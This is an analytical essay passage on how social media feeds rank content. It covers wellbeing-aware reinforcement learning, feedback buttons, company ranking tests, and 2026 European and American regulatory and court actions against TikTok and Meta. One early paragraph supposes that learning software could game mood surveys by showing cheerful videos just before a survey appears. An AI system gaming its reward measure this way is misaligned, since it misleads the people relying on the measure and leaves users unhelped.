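Reinforcement learning could in principle include wellbeing in its reward. Jain, Pitsko and colleagues (2025), in *Causally-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Emotion-Aware Social Media Recommendation*, propose this one:

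reward = engagement + α × emotional recovery + β × changes in behaviour linked to recovery

An ordinary engagement model ranks the feed until a user has had three days of mostly negative or neutral emotion. A reinforcement-learning policy then takes over and receives extra reward when the user's mood improves. In a test on 1,000 simulated users over 30 days, the average number of days in a negative state fell from 5.2 to 2.1, and the engagement reward fell by only 2.25 per cent.

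The result is weak evidence about wellbeing, because the simulation inferred emotions from engagement. It labelled users "happy" if they interacted a lot and watched consistently, "disappointed" if they engaged little, and "stressed" if they scrolled a lot but watched little. A man who watched axe videos steadily until one in the morning would count as happy, and he might count as disappointed if he put his phone down early. The emotional reward is therefore partly a reward for engagement. It also seems to have contributed little, since switching it off in a separate comparison raised the number of negative days only from 14.98 to 15.45.

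A real system would need to ask people about their mood, sleep or sense of control. Their answers would be scarcer than ratings of single videos and would depend on many things besides the feed. Learning software might also improve the answers without helping users, for example by showing cheerful videos just before the survey appears. The loss of engagement could also be larger, as it was when Carroll and colleagues trained a simulated feed to respect users' original tastes.

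### Telling the feed what to show

Users can also correct a feed themselves, and some lawmakers want these explicit requests to replace behavioural data. Two studies of YouTube's "not interested" button reached very different results. For *Does This Button Work?* (2022), the Mozilla Foundation followed 22,722 people who rejected videos through a browser extension. For a random subset, the extension sent no feedback to YouTube. Compared with that group, "not interested" prevented 11 per cent of unwanted recommendations, while "don't recommend channel" prevented 43 per cent. Alexander Liu, Siqi Wu and Paul Resnick (2024) used automated accounts to watch many videos on one topic and then try to remove it from the feed. Pressing "not interested" removed 88 per cent of the topic's videos from the home page.

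The automated accounts pressed the button repeatedly, whereas real people press it occasionally and go on watching other things. Someone determined to remove a topic can probably do so, but a few taps achieve little. Many people never try, and in a survey of 300 American YouTube users, Liu and colleagues found that 44 per cent did not know the button existed.

Better buttons alone may not help. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Shape Your Feed*, describe a test at Meta that lasted several months and covered adults in the United States and Canada. When someone gave feedback on a post, a language model offered reasons that fitted it, such as its particular subject or style. The full system also kept a written record of each person's wishes. A second model scored new posts against this record, removed those that clashed with it and re-ranked the rest:

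score = α × match with stated wishes + (1 − α) × predicted engagement

Another group got the new buttons without the re-ranking. A dagger marks changes that are not statistically significant.

| Measure | New buttons only | Buttons and re-ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks on the controls | +3.30% | +2.90% |
| Posts dismissed | +0.68%† | −1.70% |
| Posts disliked | −0.13%† | −2.74% |
| Viewing in new areas of interest | −0.03%† | +0.16% |

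People used the new controls more, but the feed improved only when the ranking acted on their requests. Meta's existing models were poor at this, as their higher predictions of a "show less" tap were about the same for posts that matched a person's stated wishes as for posts that did not (0.208 and 0.199). Xu and colleagues acknowledge that people who rarely use the controls will mostly get the ordinary ranking. They do not report the effect on time spent.

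Users' requests can also conflict with their behaviour. Meta has noted that some users like a post and then ask to see less content like it. Others may struggle to describe what they want. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), people approved of 56 per cent of the posts in a feed based on an interview about their preferences, compared with 50 per cent in a baseline feed. Approval did not reliably improve when people filled in a structured specification themselves.

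A reset is a blunter tool that clears what the system has learned, but the system starts learning again from whatever the user watches next. If someone's late-night viewing produced the old feed, the same viewing may well rebuild it. TikTok could have used the alleged placebo test of its refresh tool to measure how long a reset's effects last, but it has published no results.

### What the alternatives cost

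The evidence that ranking for quality benefits companies comes mainly from their own tests. Li et al. and Bakhshi et al. published their methods and results in research papers. Meta announced its interest survey in a blog post, which reports a test on more than 10 million users but gives no margins of error or retention figure.

| Survey added to the ranking | Length of test | Complaints | Use | Return |
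|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, Li and colleagues | 7 days | "Dissatisfied" answers −0.7 to −1.1% | Time in app +0.3 to +0.4% | Seven-day retention +0.04% |
| Likelihood of returning, Bakhshi and colleagues | 14 days | "Not interested" −2.6% | Like rate +0.17% | Sessions per user +0.03% |
| Match with interests, Meta | Not given | Low ratings −6.8% | Total engagement +5.2% | Higher, no figure |

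In all three tests, complaints fell and use rose, so a company can make some improvements in quality without losing use, at least in the first weeks. But the gains in retention are tiny. For someone who opens an app ten times a day, 0.03 per cent more sessions is about one extra visit a year.

Companies also have reasons to publish tests in which quality and use rose together, and to drop changes that reduced use. Evidence from outside the companies is more mixed. Hiding toxic posts reduced use, while the rankings in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge lowered it on some sites and raised it on others.

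The retention gains in these tests could offset only a very small loss of time. If a better ranking reduced minutes per user by 1 per cent, the company would need about 1 per cent more users to make up for it, and a gain of 0.04 per cent would replace only a twenty-fifth of the loss. On Meta's figures for the second quarter of 2026, a 1 per cent loss of revenue would be about $600 million a quarter.

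Longer tests might show larger gains, as Facebook's year-long test of fewer notifications did. Companies also used the surveys to make only small adjustments to rankings that still relied mostly on engagement. Meta describes its adjustment as a "modest boost" for videos that people would probably find interesting. A company could measure the trade-off by randomly assigning users to groups, giving the survey predictions a different weight in each group's ranking, from zero to enough to outweigh viewing time, and following the groups for a year.

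## What have courts and regulators demanded of feeds?

Platforms have given survey answers only a small part in their rankings, and a larger part could reduce the time people spend on them. Courts and regulators can force bigger changes, and in 2026 several tried. Some of their measures would change the ranking objective, which is what the scoring formula rewards. Others change the interface, for example by hiding like counts, or limit access by keeping people off an app after a certain time. The measures closest to taking effect mostly change the interface or limit access.

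| Measure | Status | What it would change |
|---|---|---|
| European findings on TikTok's addictive design, February 2026 | Preliminary | Mainly the interface |
| European findings on TikTok's recommender, November 2026 | Preliminary | Ranking objective |
| European KIDS Act | Proposed | Ranking objective, for children |
| California's law on "addictive feeds" for minors | A judge refused to block it | Data used in ranking, and access |
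| Los Angeles verdict against Meta and YouTube | Companies contesting it | Neither ranking nor interface; damages only |
| New Mexico's court order against Meta | Meta said it would appeal | Interface and access |
| American states' settlement with Meta | In force, with product changes due within six months | Interface and access, plus an optional unpersonalised feed |

### Europe's case against TikTok

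The European Commission enforces the Digital Services Act, under which the largest platforms must assess and reduce the risks their services create. In February 2026 it issued preliminary findings that TikTok's addictive design broke this law. It objected to endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and the personalised feed, and suggested that TikTok phase out endless scrolling and add effective breaks, including at night. TikTok called the findings false and said it would challenge them. Experimental evidence on these features is thin, especially for endless scrolling.

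A second case, announced on 6 November, is about how TikTok ranks videos. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a loop in which the feed shows more of whatever a user interacts with, even when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that investigators deliberately studied videos that were legal and within TikTok's own rules. The complaint is therefore about repetition, and TikTok could not settle it by deleting posts. Officials said EU regulators had never before directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender.

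The Commission wants TikTok to recommend videos according to what users explicitly say they want instead of implicit signals such as viewing time. How much this would change depends on which uses of viewing time the Commission objects to. A system can give higher scores to videos that people will watch for longer, or it can use viewing time to predict what people would say they want if asked. Kuaishou gets less than one survey answer per 10,000 video views, so a feed ranked by explicit preferences would have to predict nearly all of them, and past viewing is probably one of the better predictors. TikTok could build such a feed from data it already has if the Commission objects only to favouring videos that people will watch for longer. If the Commission also objects to using viewing time to predict preferences, the feed would work much less well for people who rarely state theirs.

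Neither version would necessarily reduce compulsive use. When Kuaishou began using answers to satisfaction surveys in its ranking, people spent slightly more time in the app. A man who tells TikTok he wants axe videos could still watch them until one in the morning. The November demand is better suited to the harm it addresses, since few people would ask for a hundred videos about sadness in a row.

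The Commission's investigators obtained TikTok's internal documents and data, and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. According to Martin, they concluded that TikTok's method of diversifying the feed doesn't work, that refreshing it helps only briefly, and that tapping "not interested" stops working after a while. This is plausible, since Mozilla found the equivalent YouTube button largely ineffective. But the Commission keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms cannot game them, which also prevents outsiders from checking the results. A sample of videos can show that a feed narrows, but investigators would also need evidence about viewers to show how the narrowing affects them.

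TikTok can examine the evidence and contest the findings before any decision. If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine the company up to 6 per cent of its annual global revenue. TikTok had not responded to Martin's request for comment when the article appeared.

### Proposals for European law

The Commission has also proposed to write part of this demand into law. Its KIDS Act, introduced in September 2026, would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when recommending content to children. Officials told reporters that the TikTok investigation directly inspired this rule.

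The word "solely" could leave the rule with little effect. Under X's August 2026 weights, the axe video scored 0.195 and the holiday photo 0.182. Suppose X added a prediction of whether viewers would call a post worthwhile, and that 90 per cent would say so of the photo and 20 per cent of the video. With a weight of 0.01 on that prediction, the scores become:

photo: 0.182 + (0.01 × 0.9) = 0.191

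video: 0.195 + (0.01 × 0.2) = 0.197

The ranking no longer depends only on engagement, but the video still comes first. The order changes only when the weight exceeds about 0.019. A regulator would therefore need to specify how much influence other signals must have, or test whether those signals change what children see.

The Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law the Commission proposed on 11 November, would define addictive design. The definition determines what a regulator has to prove. A list of features, such as endless scrolling, is easy to enforce but also covers feeds that harm nobody. A definition that requires a loss of control is closer to the underlying concern, but no published experiment has shown that a particular ranking causes dependency. Critics such as the think tank ITIF object that there is no diagnosis of social media addiction. This objection is weaker against a list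 of features, because a government can restrict a design without classifying its users as ill.

### California's law on "addictive feeds"

California's Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976) restricts the data a feed may use. *A California judge just called your feed a mirror, not free speech* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the disputed provisions. Platforms may not give minors an "addictive feed" without verifiable parental consent. A minor's default settings must turn personalisation off and limit the feed to an hour a day. By 2027, companies must also assess whether each user is a minor.

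The Act defines an addictive feed more broadly than the name suggests. With some exceptions, the definition covers any service that recommends, selects or prioritises users' posts for someone based even partly on information that the person provided or that is otherwise associated with the person or their device (quoted in Davila, 2026, *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*).

Engagement does not appear in that definition. A platform could show all teenagers the same list of posts, ranked by total likes and viewing time from all users. This ranking would be based on engagement but would fall outside the definition because it would use no information about the individual. A feed ranked by each teenager's own survey answers would fall within it, unless an exception applied, because the answers are information the user provided. The Commission wants something close to this survey-based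 feed from TikTok, so a company might have to build one feed for teenagers in Europe and another for teenagers in California.

Meta's 2020 experiment with chronological feeds is the best guide to how SB 976 would affect time on the platform, although its participants were adults who could switch to other apps with ranked feeds. A law that covers all these apps leaves teenagers fewer personalised feeds to switch to, so the fall in their total screen time could be larger.

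### Is a ranked feed a form of speech?

Meta, TikTok and Google, which owns YouTube, asked the court to suspend the law, arguing that it violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Meta (2025) argued in its complaint that its services let people share ideas and find information on any subject. The companies also relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court case that treated a platform's content moderation choices as protected expression.

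On 5 August 2026, federal judge Edward Davila refused to suspend the disputed provisions. He accepted that moderation can be expressive, because banning posts about self-harm reflects a value judgement. But he wrote that a personalised feed is "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". Stanciuc reports that he gave the example of a platform that shows someone cat videos because software predicts that the person will watch them, not because its managers think cats are good.

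This describes a ranking system's predictions better than its weights. X's model can predict 30 seconds of viewing without anyone at X having an opinion about axes. But someone decided to count seconds and to weight a reply ten times as heavily as a like. When Facebook decided in 2018 to favour exchanges between friends and family, Zuckerberg announced it as a decision about what the feed was for. A higher court could agree with Davila about prediction and still find editorial judgement in the scoring formula.

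A commentary from the American think tank AEI argues that California's law makes it harder for minors to receive speech that the First Amendment fully protects. Because this argument relies on the audience's rights, it works even if the platform isn't expressing anything itself. California can answer that the law removes no posts and that teenagers can still search for them or follow their authors. But personalisation brings rare posts to the few people who would value them, and a feed of generally popular posts does this badly. Without personalisation, a teenager with an unusual illness might never learn which accounts to follow.

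If courts treat ranking as protected speech, evidence of harm will matter much more. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors, partly because the state's studies showed correlation but did not prove that the games caused aggression. Most studies of personalised feeds and dependency have the same weakness. If ranking isn't speech, California can act on weaker evidence, as governments often do with products. Davila's ruling does not settle this, because at this stage he had to decide only whether the companies were likely to win.

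### What the verdicts say about causes

Courts have also considered whether social media harmed particular people. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a young woman who had used their apps since childhood, and awarded her $6 million. Both companies are contesting the verdict. Under California law, she had to show that their negligence was more likely than not a substantial factor in her harm, which means more than a trivial factor but not necessarily the only cause. The jurors therefore did not have to separate the effect of ranking from that of notifications or endless scrolling, or work out how she would have fared with a chronological feed.

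A New Mexico jury also found against Meta that month, imposing $375 million in penalties for misleading people about the safety of its platforms. The First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) explains that jurors had to estimate how many people under 18 in the state used the platforms because Meta had not properly informed them of the alleged risks, or would not have used them had they known. The jurors settled on 75,000 violations at the maximum of $5,000 each. That figure is an estimate of how many young people Meta misled and does not show how many became dependent.

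In the second phase of the case, which was decided without a jury, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled on 6 August that Meta had created a public nuisance, a legal term for harm to a whole community. He called its platforms "a significant contributing cause" of a mental health crisis among the state's teenagers. A company can be liable for a nuisance even if others contribute to it. IAPP's *New Mexico decree treats social media as a digital superfund site* illustrates this with the judge's comparison of Meta to a factory that adds to pollution. He found that Snapchat, TikTok, YouTube and X shared responsibility. His finding of nuisance also covered the sexual exploitation of children, which is a different harm from compulsive use.

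The order contains some new evidence about Meta's ranking, including an internal presentation from June 2023 which stated that "[t]een ranking is especially driven by engagement terms". Another, from August 2022, reported that 18.3 per cent of the teenagers who used Instagram in a week showed behaviour associated with problematic use, and that 7.4 per cent used it at hours likely to displace sleep. Together, the presentations suggest that Meta ranked heavily by engagement for an age group in which it had seen signs of these problems. They do not show that a different ranking would have reduced the problems. "Behaviour associated with" problematic use is also a looser standard than the one used in the questionnaires.

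Zachary Ward, an expert witness in health science, made the most direct attempt to measure causation. Using a 2023 survey of New Mexico pupils and earlier research, Ward estimated that one in ten of the state's children aged 11 to 17 had a mental health concern that they would not have had without social media. That group made up 21 per cent of the children who had at least one concern. These figures imply that nearly half of all the children had some concern (0.10 ÷ 0.21 ≈ 0.48).

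Ward adjusted only for the other possible causes that the survey had recorded. Such adjustments can fail badly, as they did for Twitter's notifications. The estimate also covers social media as a whole, so it cannot separate Instagram from TikTok, or ranking from messages, bullying and everything else on an app.

Even if the estimate is exactly right, it is more useful to a state than to an individual child who sues. A child picked at random from those with a concern would have a 79 per cent chance of having had one anyway. That child could not win a personal injury case with this statistic alone, and would need evidence from a doctor or from their own history. Because a verdict would depend on that evidence, it would reveal little about how common the harm is. A state can point to the total, since a tenth of its children is a very large number.

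### An order that leaves the algorithm alone

Arvind Narayanan, an expert witness on social media algorithms, testified in the First Judicial District Court that Meta could change its ranking by asking users more often what they value, relying less on implicit signals and measuring value over longer periods. Engineers elsewhere have tried much the same changes on a small scale. The judge accepted that engagement is not the only possible goal, but did not order Meta to adopt another. *Meta Pays 567 Million Dollars* (rawveg, 2026) quotes his ruling, which granted "no abatement relief relative to the design and implementation of Meta's algorithms".

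He also left endless scrolling and autoplay to lawmakers. According to a passage quoted in *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund* (Hendrix, 2026), he thought that banning them at one company could put it at an unreasonable disadvantage to its competitors. He was also concerned about the First Amendment and Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from many claims over what their users post. In the states' case against Meta, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2024) had already ruled that Section 230 protects the design of most of the disputed features, but it let the states continue with claims that Meta had failed to warn people of known risks of addiction. This helps explain why American cases have dealt much more with what companies told users than with what their formulas reward.

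Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, including $420 million for treatment, according to PPC Land's *Meta faces $567 million abatement order over teen harm in New Mexico*. *Why New Mexico v. Meta Matters* (Lubin, 2026) lists the changes Biedscheid required to the apps. For users under 18, Meta must hide like counts, stop most notifications at night and during school, show a warning at least once a week and limit use of Facebook and Instagram to a combined 90 hours a month.

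The order's limit of 90 hours a month averages three hours a day, which most teenagers would never reach. Lubin, who testified for the state, argues that the worst harm falls on the heaviest users and that averages hide it. The most active 1 per cent of New Mexico's teenagers spent more than 30 hours a week on the two apps between 2020 and 2024. They would reach the limit within three weeks and have to stop until the next month. The order would restrict the group Lubin worries about, but it would not affect a teenager who stays under the limit and loses an hour's sleep to Instagram every night.

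The changes apply only in New Mexico. *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026) reports that the order set no deadline for them. The changes also depend on Meta knowing which users are under 18, and federal privacy law limits the data it can collect from younger children to determine their age.

### The states' settlement with Meta

A larger case went to trial in Oakland, California, on 18 August. The states alleged that Meta designed features that drive compulsive use by children and misled families about the risks. Eight days later Meta settled with 51 attorneys general, representing states, territories and the District of Columbia, so the trial produced no verdict on causation. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved the agreement the same day. According to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026),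 Meta then had six months to change its products, which gives it until about the end of February 2027. Orlando Weekly reports that Florida refused to join the settlement and is continuing its own case.

*Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) lists the settlement's terms for users under 18. By default, Meta will limit them to two hours a day and block the apps between midnight and six in the morning, and only a parent can lift either restriction. It will silence notifications overnight and during school hours, and hide like counts from these users. It must also offer them a feed that is not personalised.

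That last term is the only one that changes how posts are ordered, and it affects only teenagers who choose it. Many may not, since people often keep default settings, as the Netflix users who disliked autoplay did. European law already requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling, but the Commission still considers TikTok's main feed harmful enough to challenge.

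The time limits could do more than TikTok's own, because teenagers could override those with a passcode but would need a parent to override these. According to the Daily Journal, Gonzalez Rogers was concerned about ways round the controls and about teenagers whose parents are unwilling or unable to supervise them. These teenagers may also be more vulnerable than most.

The limits could also weaken Meta's incentive to make its apps addictive, as in Ichihashi and Kim's model, but only if they are close to what users would choose for themselves. Someone who wants to spend 30 minutes a day on Instagram but spends 90 is under the two-hour limit, so Meta would still gain from each of the extra 60 minutes.

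Rival apps also limit the effect, since a teenager locked out of Instagram can open TikTok. The settlement would therefore tighten Meta's daily limit to one hour, and its night block to 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., if other platforms agree to similar terms. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026) puts Meta's total payment at $12.2 billion, rising to as much as $17.1 billion if companies such as TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube agree. Gonzalez Rogers doubted that they would, because they are not parties to the case. TikTok has reached a separate settlement with Alabama, but European officials told Martin that it "does not go as deep" into the recommender as their own findings.

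Meta will make the payments over ten years, so the minimum averages about $1.2 billion a year, or roughly half of 1 per cent of its advertising revenue at the second-quarter 2026 rate. The amount does not depend on how long people spend on Facebook and Instagram. If a new ranking increased adults' time there by 1 per cent, Meta would owe the states nothing more and could keep the extra revenue.
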